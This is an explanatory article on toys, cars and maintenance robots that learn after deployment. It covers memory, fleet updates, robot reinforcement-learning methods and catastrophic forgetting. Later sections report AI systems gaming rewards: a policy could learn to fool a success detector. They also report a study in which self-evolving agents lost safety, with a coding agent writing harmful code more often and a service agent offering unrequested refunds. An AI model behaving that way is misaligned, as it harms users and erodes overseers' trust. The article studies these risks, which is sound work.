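# Toys, cars and industrial maintenance machines that learn in use from people and other robots: prospects and safety

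## What does it mean for a toy, a car or a maintenance machine to learn in use?

A machine learns in use when its own experience after purchase or installation causes a lasting change in its behaviour. In most products with a learned model, engineers train and test the model before shipping it, and the model then stays the same until the maker sends an update. Some toys, cars and factory machines already learn in use, to very different degrees.

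Moflin is a furry robot pet from the electronics maker Casio. Casio tells buyers that it comes to recognise its owner's voice and manner, with "limited emotions" and "immature movements" on day 1, the first signs of attachment around day 25 and a clear range of expressive reactions by day 50. designboom's *casio's AI pet robot moflin gets emotionally attached with owners* describes part of the mechanism: the robot registers petting, holding and talking as positive and neglect as negative, and updates a log of emotional data to match. The pet's reactions change with the log, while its body and sensors stay fixed, and the program that turns log entries into movements can stay fixed too.

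Cars learn through software updates from their maker. *Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M)* (Pilly, 2019), a set of slides for a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, shows how this worked at the time. Each car logs what led up to a "surprise event", such as a human taking over or a crash. The logs go to the cloud, where the developers retrain the shared base model and test all its core capabilities, and the fleet receives an update several weeks later. An individual car does not learn between updates, so it can make the same mistake at the same confusing roadworks on Monday and again on Friday.

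The closest commercial example for maintenance is a general factory robot. Evertiq's *Reimagine Robotics goes public with robots that 'learn on the job'* (2026) describes a company developing robots that workers can teach directly. By the company's own account, a worker shows the robot a task, watches it try and corrects it on the spot, so the factory doesn't have to call in a specialist programmer. The correction changes how the robot does one job, but not its hardware. A maintenance version might learn from a technician that the cover on one pump sticks and needs a second pull.

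### Parameters, memory and what counts as learning

A learned model consists largely of parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Training adjusts them. A model is frozen if its parameters do not change while it is in use. In a machine that moves, the model usually supplies a policy, the rule by which the machine chooses an action from what it senses. Developers often train policies by reinforcement learning, in which the machine tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn more reward (a score). Stored memory holds facts or past episodes that the machine saves and consults later without changing its parameters.

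Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Robots*, give a notation that makes the difference plain. Slightly simplified, a robot's next action is

action = π_θ(h, C)

where π is the policy, θ its parameters, h the history of the current attempt and C the context, meaning instructions, demonstrations, corrections and retrieved memories. Experience can alter later behaviour by changing θ or by changing C. Their example is a packing robot that can already grasp every part. It may still need a demonstration to learn the order of the parts, and that order can sit in C while θ stays as it was. Where the change sits determines what it costs to acquire, how long it lasts and how someone can reset it.

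Some writers reserve the word "learning" for changes to θ. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* takes that line and compares a chatbot with a memory feature to a man who cannot form new memories and has to check his notes. The wider sense is more useful for products, because a child or a driver meets the changed behaviour wherever the machine happens to store the change. Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, a survey of human-shaped robots, also count changes to memory, but they set three conditions for what they call self-evolution. The update must come from the robot's experience or from human feedback, it must last, and the robot must have some means of starting the process itself. The third condition would rule out a car that waits for its maker to retrain it. (The EU Machinery Regulation has a similar-sounding term, "self-evolving behaviour", and leaves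 it undefined.)

### Four arrangements

Machines can be ordered by how freely they change after sale.

| Arrangement | What changes after sale | How to undo a bad change | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Nothing, until the maker replaces the model | Nothing to undo | Standard in products |
| Frozen model with stored memory or user settings | Saved facts, episodes and preferences | Delete the entry or reset the memory | On sale in chatbots and companion toys; under study in robots |
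| Fleet learning with tested releases | The shared model, for every machine at once | Rollback: return to an earlier version known to work | In use for cars and online services |
| Parameters that change on the machine itself | The model inside one machine | Restore a saved copy of the parameters, if one exists | Mostly research |

A machine can respond to people without learning from them. In *AI-powered children's toys are here, but are they safe?*, Bacon (2025) explains that current talking toys pick up a child's request through a microphone, connect over Wi-Fi and use a large language model to generate a reply. Every conversation differs, but a child's praise for an answer does not change the model's weights. Much of the celebrated work in reinforcement learning also used policies that developers trained beforehand and then held fixed. In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) list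 systems of this kind that beat champions at Go and at a racing game, steered stratospheric balloons and controlled a fusion reactor's plasma. They call this practice "train-then-fix", in which developers retrain a system only after its performance has visibly dropped.

Adding stored memory is the easiest way to make such a machine adapt. Companion toys are already sold on this promise. The Straits Times' *Consumers warming to 'emotional' AI toys* describes devices that learn users' habits and emotions, and the Chinese retailer JD.com sold nearly 7 million units in this category in 2025. This marketing doesn't show whether anything changes beyond a saved profile. In robotics, the approach has some experimental support. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (2026) keeps the robot's model frozen and adds verified new cases to a growing store beside it. The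 store did better than LoRA, a method that trains small extra layers on top of a frozen model, on both parts of a standard test suite and on every physical robot. It started from one demonstration per task, while LoRA had ten. These results come from the method's own developers. A saved correction also helps only while the conditions behind it still hold.

Fleet learning pools the experience of many machines to improve a model that all of them then use. Each cycle can be far shorter than the several weeks in Pilly's diagram. Behdin and colleagues describe Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers collect users' reactions, retrain the model and release it again every one and a half to two hours. One resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. The ride-hailing company Lyft went further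 in 2021 with a matching algorithm that updates itself from live results, and credits it with more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. Lyft's engineers conceded that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and they ran extensive trials before the global rollout. Both systems are pure software, and a programmer can dismiss a poor code suggestion with a keystroke, while a robot arm's mistake could be much more serious. Work on physical fleets is still at the research stage. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) updates one general robot policy during deployment, across several real-world tasks, because the usual cycle of collecting data, training and releasing adapts slowly.

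The least restricted way to learn in use is to let the parameters change on the machine itself. Hava Siegelmann, who managed the DARPA programme, gave the example of a car that gets better on snowy roads each time it drives on them (Siegelmann, in *Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M)*). Two cars of the same model would then drive differently after one winter in different towns, and testing one would reveal less about how the other drives. The known technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an old skill when it trains on something new. Nguyen and colleagues observe that researchers are therefore moving from changing the main weights directly to adding small, reversible modules.

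### A fast loop and a slow loop

A machine that learns in use runs on two time scales. In the fast loop, which takes milliseconds to seconds, it acts. Nguyen and colleagues write this as

a_t = π_τ(x_t)

where x_t is what the robot senses at moment t, a_t is the action and π_τ is the policy installed at present. The slow loop takes hours to months and changes the machine. In simplified form,

s_{τ+1} = E(s_τ, e_τ)

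The state s_τ is everything adjustable in the robot: its policy, perception, memory and planning routine, and the software's record of the robot's body, including calibration and wear. The experience gathered since the last update is e_τ, and the procedure E turns the old state and new experience into the next state. The state stays fixed while the robot acts, and the robot adopts a proposed new state only if it falls inside a permitted region. The long-run objective adds up useful work and subtracts penalties for changing faster than anyone can verify and for losing skills the robot already had.

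The pause between updates gives people time to inspect a change before it reaches a road or a nursery. Several weeks are enough for a full set of tests, while two hours allow little more than automated checks. Stored memory can shrink the pause to almost nothing, because a worker's correction may alter the machine's next attempt. A machine with a frozen model can therefore change faster than a car whose maker retrains its weights every month. Some designs remove the pause altogether. Transformer describes Titans, a Google architecture in which a small memory module updates its own weights in real time while the core model stays frozen. Pilly's slides suggest using idle hours to keep the two loops apart, so that a car attends to the road while driving and replays old experience while parked.

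### Why change a machine after sale?

The case for learning in use starts from distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained or tested on and those in which it is now used. Mendez Mendez (2023), in *Embodied lifelong learning for decision making*, lists its sources for a home robot. People's preferences and requests change. Owners replace appliances, move the furniture, remodel, or take the robot to a new house. The robot also changes when its motors degrade or somebody upgrades a sensor. Training on more data today does not solve this problem if the home will look different in three years.

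Behdin and colleagues add that a machine's own actions change the world it has to deal with, which is easier to overlook. When Lyft's algorithm sends a driver to a passenger, it also moves that driver away from everyone else. They also note that many robots learn in simulation, but real friction and mass differ from the simulated values and keep drifting as parts wear. The CFAM experiments give some direct evidence that failing to adapt hurts performance, since the fixed policy got worse over the later part of the deployment while the adapting system continued to improve.

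In *Learning on the Job*, Liu (2020) recalls a self-driving car he worked on that stopped in the middle of an open road during a test and would not move. Back at the laboratory, the team found that a sensor had picked up a small pebble. Liu argues that if the car had been able to take instruction, the people inside could have told it to go ahead, and it would have had no trouble the next time. Similarly, he argues that a passenger who says "slow down" should not have to repeat it on every trip.

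The pebble story also shows a risk of learning in use. If a car learns from one passenger to drive over small objects, that lesson will sooner or later be wrong. Liu accepts the general point that a self-driving car should not learn by trial and error on the road unless something guarantees that no trial ends in catastrophe.

### Whether a frozen machine would do

The alternative is to train a model so broadly that it can cope with new surroundings without learning in use, and to replace it occasionally with a better one that has passed its tests. Recent results make this more plausible. On 17 September 2026 the Californian company Figure published results from trials of Helix 2.5, a model for its humanoid robot, in 30 homes that the robot had never entered. According to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*, Figure used a fixed version of the system for each task and did not adapt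 it from house to house. The robot tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and it finished the whole task in 56% of trials. An otherwise comparable model without the prior training on human behaviour did so in 9%.

These are company figures without independent review, and Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* judges 56% insufficient for everyday chores. More importantly, Figure compared two frozen models, so the trials don't show how much a robot that adapted to each home would have gained. The trials also took place in unfamiliar homes, whereas much of the argument for learning in use concerns what happens after months in the same home.

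Behdin and colleagues, who argue for never-ending learning, accept that a fixed policy is enough when the task lies within the system's capacity, as with a checkers program that has provably solved the game. Their argument applies only when the task exceeds that capacity and the machine keeps receiving a reward signal after deployment. Lyft can count completed rides, but a toy has no comparable measure of whether it was good for a child, and a maintenance robot may get no signal for months about whether a repair held.

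Stored memory and tested releases therefore look sufficient for much of what people want from these products. A preferred driving speed or the layout of a plant can go into memory, and a new kind of roadworks can go into the next release. Updating parameters on the machine makes most sense when a change is specific to that machine, happens faster than releases arrive and is too intricate to describe in a note, as with the feel of a worn joint. Even then, the machine need not learn everything this way. Mendez Mendez proposes that people write the safety-critical modules, such as obstacle avoidance, and let the robot learn the rest, such as how to grasp.

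### From adaptive control to DARPA's programme

Self-adjusting machines predate the use of neural networks in products. From the 1950s, control engineers built adaptive controllers, at first largely for aircraft, whose response to the controls changes with speed and altitude. Such a controller tunes, on the machine itself, a few parameters in an equation that engineers wrote. This change is narrow enough to analyse, and for some designs engineers can prove that the system stays stable. Developmental robotics, which took shape around 2000, had broader aims. Drawing on child psychology, its researchers wanted robots to build up skills in stages by exploring their bodies and surroundings and by interacting with people. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) counts both traditions among the foundations of today's work on machines that sense and act in the physical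 world.

DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines programme, under way by 2018, put the problem of the frozen model at its centre. Siegelmann told her audience that both hand-written algorithms and machine learning were "frozen after preparation phase", with no way to prepare for every eventuality. She listed five core capabilities for a lifelong learning system:

- continual learning during operation
- adaptation to new tasks without forgetting old ones
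- perception guided by the current goal
- selective plasticity, or knowing when to learn and when to hold still
- safety and monitoring, which she glossed as "ensuring correct behavior in a system that continues to change"

So safety was part of the specification from early on, but the six research ideas she proposed in her slides as possible solutions dealt with learning, memory and recovery from damage, not monitoring. Pilly, whose laboratory worked under the programme, wrote in 2019 that the car makers' cycle of logging, retraining and releasing was "not sustainable without automated continual learning". In 2026 Nguyen and colleagues found that most humanoid systems still do not change once deployed.

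## How does a machine learn on the job, and what can it lose by learning?

A robot can learn on the job by copying the people who correct it, by trying actions and keeping those that score well, or by combining the two. Each approach has worked on real robot arms, mostly in laboratories and with people nearby. Updates that add a skill can also damage existing skills, including some that kept the robot safe.

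### Copying corrections made during work

In the simplest form of imitation, called behavioural cloning, a person steers the robot through a task several times and a computer trains a policy to reproduce what the person did in each situation. Errors compound, because a small error takes the robot into a situation no demonstration covered, where its next error is likely to be bigger. Corrections made while the robot works supply training examples from those situations.

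*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes Sirius, a system built on this principle. A robot arm works at its task while a person watches and takes over with a hand-held controller whenever something goes wrong. Meanwhile, a computer trains a new policy on everything recorded so far, and the arm uses that policy in the next round.

Some of the recorded actions are mistakes, so Sirius does not copy everything equally. It sorts the data into demonstrations, human interventions, ordinary robot actions and the 15 robot actions just before each intervention. Those 15 actions cover about two seconds, which was the operator's average reaction time, and they probably contain the error. Training then maximises the average of

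w(c) · log π(a | s), with w(c) = P*(c) / P(c)

Here s is the situation, a is the recorded action and c is its class. P(c) is the class's actual share of the data, and P*(c) is the share the designers want it to have. Sirius raises the share of interventions to one half, cuts the share of actions before an intervention to zero, keeps demonstrations at their actual share and gives the rest to ordinary robot actions. In an invented dataset with 20% demonstrations, 10% interventions, 5% pre-intervention actions and 65% ordinary actions, each intervention would have a weight of 5, each pre-intervention action a weight of 0 and each ordinary action a weight of about 0.46.

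Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks (fitting a nut over a column and hanging a tool on a hook) and two real ones (placing gears on shafts and packing coffee pods). The robot started from 30 to 80 demonstrations, depending on the task. It then worked through three rounds, each lasting until the operator had supplied a third as much correction data as there was demonstration data at the start. In total, the corrections involved about as much human steering as the demonstrations. The team measured human effort by the amount of this data rather than in hours.

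The person and robot together completed every task. Over the rounds, the robot succeeded more often on its own, and the operator stepped in for a smaller share of the time. After three rounds, Sirius beat the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on the real arm. The real-robot figures come from one training run per method and 32 trials. Each task had only one operator, whose skill and nerves affected the data. The operator had to watch constantly, even when the robot needed little help.

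In the study, a reinforcement learning method did poorly on the data that Sirius had collected. Because the operator rescued every attempt, all the recorded attempts ended in success, and the algorithm struggled to identify which actions were more valuable. This matters for any product with a supervisor, because close supervision protects the equipment but also removes most of the evidence about failure.

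### Trial and error with a person at the controls

A robot that learns by imitation rarely becomes better than its teacher. One that learns by reinforcement can, because it is rewarded for results rather than for copying the teacher. On real hardware, however, random trials take a long time and can break things.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, made this practical with a system called HIL-SERL. Training goes as follows:

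1. An operator steers the arm to collect about 200 examples of a finished task and 1,000 of an unfinished one, which takes around five minutes. A small model trained on them becomes the reward. It gives one point when the task looks complete and nothing otherwise.
2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The robot practises. The operator interrupts when it gets stuck or heads for trouble, often at first and less and less later on.
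4. A separate computer process keeps updating the policy during practice and sends the new version to the robot. Half of each batch of training data comes from human examples and half from practice.

At the centre is a function Q(s, a), which estimates how much reward will follow if the robot takes action a in situation s. Each update moves that estimate towards

r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ and a′ are the next situation and action, and γ is a number slightly below 1. A point earned at the end of a task thereby raises the estimated worth of the action before it, then of the one before that, back to the start. Since γ shrinks every delayed reward, the robot also learns to finish sooner.

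The results for five of the tasks give an idea of the range:

| Task | Training time | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL | Time per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s → 4.8 s |
| Clipping a cable in place | 1.25 h | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s → 4.2 s |
| Fitting a car dashboard part with two arms | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s → 8.8 s |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s → 7.2 s |
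| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 h | 8% | 100% | Not given |

The imitation column shows a separate policy, not the same robot before practice. That policy learned by copying people, in most cases with the same number of attempts and a similar amount of correction. A policy given neither demonstrations nor corrections succeeded in 0% of trials on all three tasks where the team tried it. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections during practice, reinforcement learning reached 100% at flipping an object in a pan, 48% at inserting the memory card and 0% on the dashboard task. So on the harder tasks, the robot depended on a person to correct it when it got stuck.

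Each score of 100% in the table comes from 100 trials, so the true failure rate could still be up to about 3%. On a line that inserts 1,000 cards a day, that could mean as many as 30 failures a day. Each policy also covered only one narrow task at one workstation, and the engineers used scripted movements to join the steps of longer jobs. It seems a factory could train a policy with a few hours of supervised practice at installation and then keep it fixed.

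### Improving a general robot model from its own attempts

The newest robots often use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. One such model can attempt many tasks, but rarely performs them as reliably as a business needs. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, the method the company Physical Intelligence used to train its model on what happened when robots ran it.

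The model first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many types of robot. Robots then attempted a particular task, and people marked each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts, an expert stood by to take over. A second network, the value function, learned from these records to predict how many steps remained until success.

That prediction lets the computer grade individual actions, although people grade only whole attempts. Every step costs one point and a failed attempt costs a large penalty, so the value V of a situation is minus the expected number of steps left. The advantage of an action is

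A = (reward over the next N steps) + V(after N steps) − V(now)

With N = 50, suppose the value function predicts 400 more steps now and 320 more after the next 50. The advantage is −50 − 320 + 400 = +30, because the robot got 30 steps further than predicted. If the second prediction were 380 instead, the advantage would be −30. (The team rescales these numbers, but the idea is the same.) The model then trains on all the data, good and bad, with each action labelled "positive" or "negative" according to its advantage. When the robot goes to work, its operators set the label to "positive", so the robot produces the kind of action that went with better than predicted progress.

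Human corrections always receive the positive label, which assumes that the expert was right. But Amin and colleagues concede that even experts' corrections vary in quality, and that experts have little control over finer details such as speed.

For folding T-shirts and shorts, the team collected 300 attempts on four robots in each of two rounds, without corrections. For assembling cardboard boxes, each of two rounds had 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with an expert ready to intervene. If every box attempt had used the full ten minutes allowed, they would have taken 320 robot-hours in total. People also had to judge the outcomes and reset the scene between attempts.

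On the two hardest tasks, making espresso and folding mixed laundry, successes per hour more than doubled and the failure rate fell by about half compared with the same model after ordinary training on demonstrations of the task. Final success rates were above 90% on every task except mixed laundry. In a separate test, the team targeted one recurring error, folding a shirt with the collar facing down, and after two rounds of 600 attempts the robot met a strict standard 97% of the time. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours. All of these results come from the company's own evaluation.

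Output on the box task dropped before it rose, and it reached about twice its starting level only after the second round. A customer would have a slower machine in the meantime and no way to know whether the drop was temporary.

Between rounds, RECAP goes back to the original pre-trained model and trains it again on all the task data gathered so far, instead of building on the latest version. The team found that this helped to avoid drift over repeated updates. It takes more computing, but damage done in one round does not automatically pass into the next.

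Much of the research on VLAs uses simulation instead, where fresh experience is cheap. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that minimises

L = −E[ min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) · A ) ]

A is again the advantage, and ρ is the new policy's probability of an action divided by the old policy's. The clip removes any further benefit from moving ρ beyond a narrow band, which keeps each update small. PPO works best if the robot collects new attempts after every few updates. That was impractical for Amin and colleagues with real robots, and when they applied a version of PPO to their recorded shirt-folding data, it did much worse than RECAP. RECAP's experiments produced a separate specialist for each task, whereas *Learning While Deploying* trained a single general policy.

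### Learning during the test itself

Some researchers want robots to improve on a task without a human marking the results. *EVOLVE-VLA* (2025) lets a model practise in a simulated test environment and replaces the human judge with a learned estimate of task progress. Because this estimate is noisy, the method averages it over time and starts with short stretches of a task before extending them. The success rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on long tasks and by 22 points when the model had only one demonstration to learn from. On tasks with no demonstrations, it rose from 0% to 20.8%.

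Raising the success rate from zero to one in five without a lesson is a scientific result, but a robot that fails four times out of five is far from ready for a home or an industrial plant. The failures also happened in simulation, so they did no damage.

TT-VLA, a method published in 2026, goes further and adjusts the policy within a single attempt, using changes in estimated progress as its reward. Nobody can test the adjusted policy before the robot acts on it. This counts as learning in use only if the system keeps the change after the attempt ends, since otherwise the robot returns to its original policy. But keeping the change means that every attempt also updates the robot's software without testing.

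### Why new learning can erase an old skill

Catastrophic forgetting can happen even with a sound algorithm and a single parameter. Suppose a machine has one parameter, w, and its error ("loss") on an old task is (w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. The machine then trains on a new task with loss (w + 1)², which is lowest at w = −1. Training on the new task alone moves w from 1 to −1, which raises the loss on the old task from 0 to 4. The machine can't detect this increase from the new data.

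The designers can add a penalty for leaving the old solution, so that training minimises

(w + 1)² + λ(w − 1)²

where λ sets how much the old solution matters. At the minimum the slope is zero, so 2(w + 1) + 2λ(w − 1) = 0, which gives

w = (λ − 1) / (λ + 1)

| λ | w | Loss on old task | Loss on new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

With λ = 0, the machine forgets the old skill completely. With λ = 1, it is mediocre at both tasks, and with λ = 3, it keeps most of the old skill but learns little of the new one. No value of λ makes it good at both. Nguyen and colleagues call the two sides of this trade-off stability (keeping old skills) and plasticity (learning new ones). They also point out that some forgetting is necessary in a changing environment. For example, a home robot should forget where the sofa was before someone moved it.

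The problem is easier to solve in real networks than the table suggests, because they have billions of parameters. Suppose we add a second parameter v, initially 0, that has no effect on the old task, and the new loss is (w + v + 1)². The machine can now keep w = 1, set v = −2 and have zero loss on both tasks. A large network often has a solution that preserves the old skill, but nothing in ordinary training favors it. The common remedies are different ways of steering training toward such a solution.

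### Replay, protected parameters and add-on modules

**Replay** means mixing old examples into the new training data. In the one-parameter case it has the same effect as the penalty, since training on the old task with weight λ adds exactly λ(w − 1)² to the loss. HIL-SERL uses a form of replay when it draws half of each batch from human examples.

A machine that keeps its old examples needs more storage and computing time as it ages. In a home or a nursery, those examples may also be recordings of people. Liu and colleagues tested how much a robot can discard. In one simulated task, the robot had accumulated more than 3,000 recorded attempts, and they capped its memory at 500. Of the five rules they tried for choosing what to discard, only one performed as well as keeping everything, or even better. That rule discarded the attempts with the fewest human interventions first, so it kept those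 in which people had helped most, and training took about half as long.

**Elastic weight consolidation** protects parameters and needs no old recordings once it has measured which ones matter. Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017). Training minimises

L_new(θ) + (λ/2) · Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

where θ*_i is the old value of parameter i and F_i estimates how strongly the old task depends on it. In the two-parameter example, F is large for w and zero for v, so w stays put, v does the learning and neither task suffers. A uniform penalty that protected both parameters equally, with λ = 1 as in the one-parameter formula, would move both and leave a loss of about 0.44 on each task.

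This remedy requires storing two extra numbers for every parameter, its old value and its importance. π∗0.6 has close to five billion parameters, so it would need nearly ten billion extra numbers. The importance scores are approximate, because they treat parameters one at a time although a skill often depends on combinations of them. And as a machine collects skills, more of its parameters become hard to change, until it has difficulty learning anything new.

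**Add-on modules** add a small number of new parameters and train only those, leaving the main ones unchanged. LoRA, mentioned earlier as an alternative to stored memory, adds the product of two thin tables to a large table of parameters. If the large table is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin ones are 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, the thin tables hold about 131,000 parameters, less than 1% of the large table's 16.8 million. If an update goes wrong, removing the module restores the original exactly.

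A small module can hold only a limited change. A machine with a separate module for each task needs a way to choose the right one, and the modules share little of what they learn. A more serious safety problem is that an active module changes the machine's output even though the original parameters are frozen, so it can override a cautious response that those parameters would otherwise produce.

### When a network stops being able to learn

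A machine that learns for years may also become unable to learn anything new. Dohare and colleagues demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) by training a network on a long series of simple tasks, each to tell two kinds of image apart. In the 2023 preprint, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as that of a far simpler linear model. This differs from forgetting because accuracy was measured on the task the network had just been training on.

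They found the same thing with a simulated four-legged robot that had to relearn to walk whenever the friction between its feet and the floor changed. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm did well at first, but its performance later collapsed. A product that passes a test of adaptation in its first month could therefore still fail to adapt in its fifth year.

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly resets a small fraction of the network's least useful units to random values, and it kept the networks able to learn. The drawback for safety is that the method measures usefulness by a unit's recent contribution, so it may reset a unit that matters only in an emergency and has contributed nothing for months.

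### How safe behaviour wears away

A maintenance robot might learn in factory training to release its grip and back off when a person's sleeve gets caught, then never need that skill during a year of normal work. Every update from that year's experience improves its ordinary jobs, but none includes a test of the release. If the release depends on the same parameters as the ordinary jobs, it can degrade while every performance figure the owner sees goes up.

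The remedies for forgetting don't solve this automatically. Replay from a memory that drops its oldest entries first would lose the factory drills before anything else. Elastic weight consolidation averages importance over the recorded data, so if one recorded action in 10,000 belongs to the emergency release, its parameters get one ten-thousandth of the protection they would have if the robot used the skill constantly. The designers would have to decide in advance which rare skills matter, keep examples of them permanently and test them after every update. Nguyen and colleagues found that existing humanoid systems do not explicitly prevent the loss of safety-critical capabilities. (How to measure such losses over a machine's life is part of the problem of approving it.)

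Safe behaviour can also disappear because the reward does not measure it. RECAP subtracts one point for every step. An arm that pauses to check for a hand makes no progress during the pause, so the pause tends to receive a negative label. The pause would survive only if the people who judge attempts failed those without it, or if skipping it led to failures often enough for the value function to learn the connection. This is an inference from the formula, and the team did not observe it in its espresso or laundry trials.

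The risk increases when the machine produces its own reward. HIL-SERL's success detector typically scored above 95% on test data, and the team sometimes collected additional examples to correct false alarms. The remaining errors matter because reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores well. If the detector counts a memory card resting on its slot as inserted, a policy can learn to rest the card there and stop. In HIL-SERL, a person is watching and can notice. A system that estimates its own progress and trains on that estimate, as in test-time learning, has no such check, so its score can rise while its work gets worse. A toy that inferred a child's happiness from laughter would have the same flaw.

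Learning may also hide a hardware fault. If a policy gradually compensates for a worn joint, the robot still does its job, but the technician loses an early sign of the wear. *Physical AI* treats learning from operation without hiding hardware drift as a separate problem.

### What happened to software agents that changed themselves

The most direct evidence that self-improvement can reduce safety comes from software. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao and colleagues (2025) studied agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by running code and using other tools. They examined four things an agent can change about itself: the model's parameters, its memory of past tasks, the tools it builds or borrows, and the order in which it does its work. For each, they compared the agent's safety before and after it had improved itself at its normal job. Shao and colleagues use "misevolution"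 for the resulting decline in safety, which occurred without anyone attacking the agents or trying to make them less safe.

The clearest figures are for learning through memory. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, at first refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful software, but only 54.4% after it had accumulated experience from ordinary programming tasks. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's parameters had not changed, but the agent was consulting a record of successful jobs, in all of which writing the code had been the right thing to do.

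The same study describes a customer service agent whose memory showed that refunds were associated with high satisfaction scores. It began to offer refunds to people who had not asked for them. This is the flawed reward problem again, but without any retraining. Other agents wrote tools with security holes and later reused them, or adopted outside tools without noticing that they contained malicious code. Reminding the coding agent that its memories were only for reference restored some, but not all, of the caution it had lost.

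These percentages do not apply to robots. They measure refusals of written requests, while much of a robot's safety depends on how hard it pushes and how close it comes to people. A software agent can also go through thousands of tasks in the time a robot arm needs for a few dozen. Sirius and RECAP changed a robot's policy only between rounds of work, though HIL-SERL and TT-VLA update it while the robot practises or acts. Some robots also have force limits and emergency stops that learning cannot alter, and a coding agent may lack such safeguards.

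The mechanism carries over, particularly to robots that use a language model to plan. A plant robot might remember 500 jobs in which it was right to open the cabinet when asked, and then get a request it should refuse. Its memory would contain many examples of opening the cabinet and perhaps none of refusing. A bad entry is easy to delete, but the coding agent shows that even a frozen model needs new safety tests as its memory grows.

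## How does a machine learn what a person wants?

HIL-SERL and RECAP both learned from a definition of success that people supplied, but a person at home rarely supplies one. Someone who wants a robot to carry a cup carefully may say "watch out", choose the slower of two options, push the arm or do nothing. The machine can record this behaviour, but it has to infer the aim behind it.

In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine works out a whole reward function from behaviour. It starts from the actions of someone who presumably acts well and looks for a reward that would explain them.

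### The usual model of a person

To get from actions back to aims, the machine needs an assumption about how aims lead to actions. Most researchers assume that people tend to do what serves their aim, but imperfectly:

P(a | g) = exp(β · V(a, g)) / Σ exp(β · V(a′, g))

Here a is an action, g is a possible aim and V(a, g) is the value of the action to a person with that aim. The sum runs over every action a′ the person could take. Researchers call such a person "noisily rational".

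The number β describes how reliably people act on their aims. At β = 0, every action is equally likely whatever the person wants, so a machine learns nothing about their aims by watching them. As β grows, the probability of the best action approaches 1. In between, people make mistakes, but serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones.

Suppose a robot is carrying a cup and gives equal probability to two aims, that the person wants the cup low and that the person merely wants speed. The person can push the arm down, push it forward or leave it alone. These values are invented:

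| Action | Value if the person wants the cup low | Value if the person wants speed |
|---|---|---|
| Push down | 2 | 0 |
| Push forward | 0 | 2 |
| Leave alone | 1 | 1 |

With β = 1, the three exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11. A person who wants the cup low therefore pushes down with probability 7.39/11.11 = 0.67, and a person who wants speed does so with probability 1/11.11 = 0.09. The person now pushes down once. By Bayes' rule,

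P(low | push down) = (0.5 × 0.67) / (0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.09) = 0.88

The same push would give 62% with β = 0.25 and over 99% with β = 3. If the designers set β too high, an accidental bump can greatly change the robot's behaviour, but if they set it too low, people have to repeat their corrections.

A second downward push raises the probability to 98% if it is separate evidence. One long push that the sensors register ten times should count only once. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) addresses a related weakness by interpreting a series of corrections together instead of each one alone.

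### Learning from a push

Robots that work near people usually treat a push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the most common method, the arm gives way like a spring and returns to its planned path when the person lets go. So a robot that carries a mug too high will keep doing so unless someone holds the arm down for the whole movement.

In 2017, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treated the push as information about the aim. Their robot scores each possible path on a few features, such as height above the table, and gives each feature a weight. When someone pushes, the software bends the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push and takes the result as the path the person wanted. It then changes each weight:

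new weight = old weight + α · (feature total on the bent path − feature total on the planned path)

where α sets the size of the step. If the height total is 10 on the planned path and 7 on the bent one, and α is 0.1, the weight on height goes from 0 to −0.3. Height now counts against a path, so the robot replans and keeps the mug lower after the person has let go.

The team tested this on a seven-jointed arm with ten participants, all with technical backgrounds. In the three tasks, participants had to make the robot keep a cup upright, stay near the table or avoid passing over a laptop. Each person tried every task twice with the learning robot and twice with impedance control. With the learning robot, they used significantly less force and spent less time pushing, and the robot's paths were closer to the intended ones. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well the robot understood them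 at 5.1 on average, against 1.7 for impedance control.

Participants did not find the learning robot any easier to predict (4.7 against 4.9). One said that after a hard push it would sometimes "fall into another mode". People could get the behaviour they wanted without being able to tell what the robot had learned.

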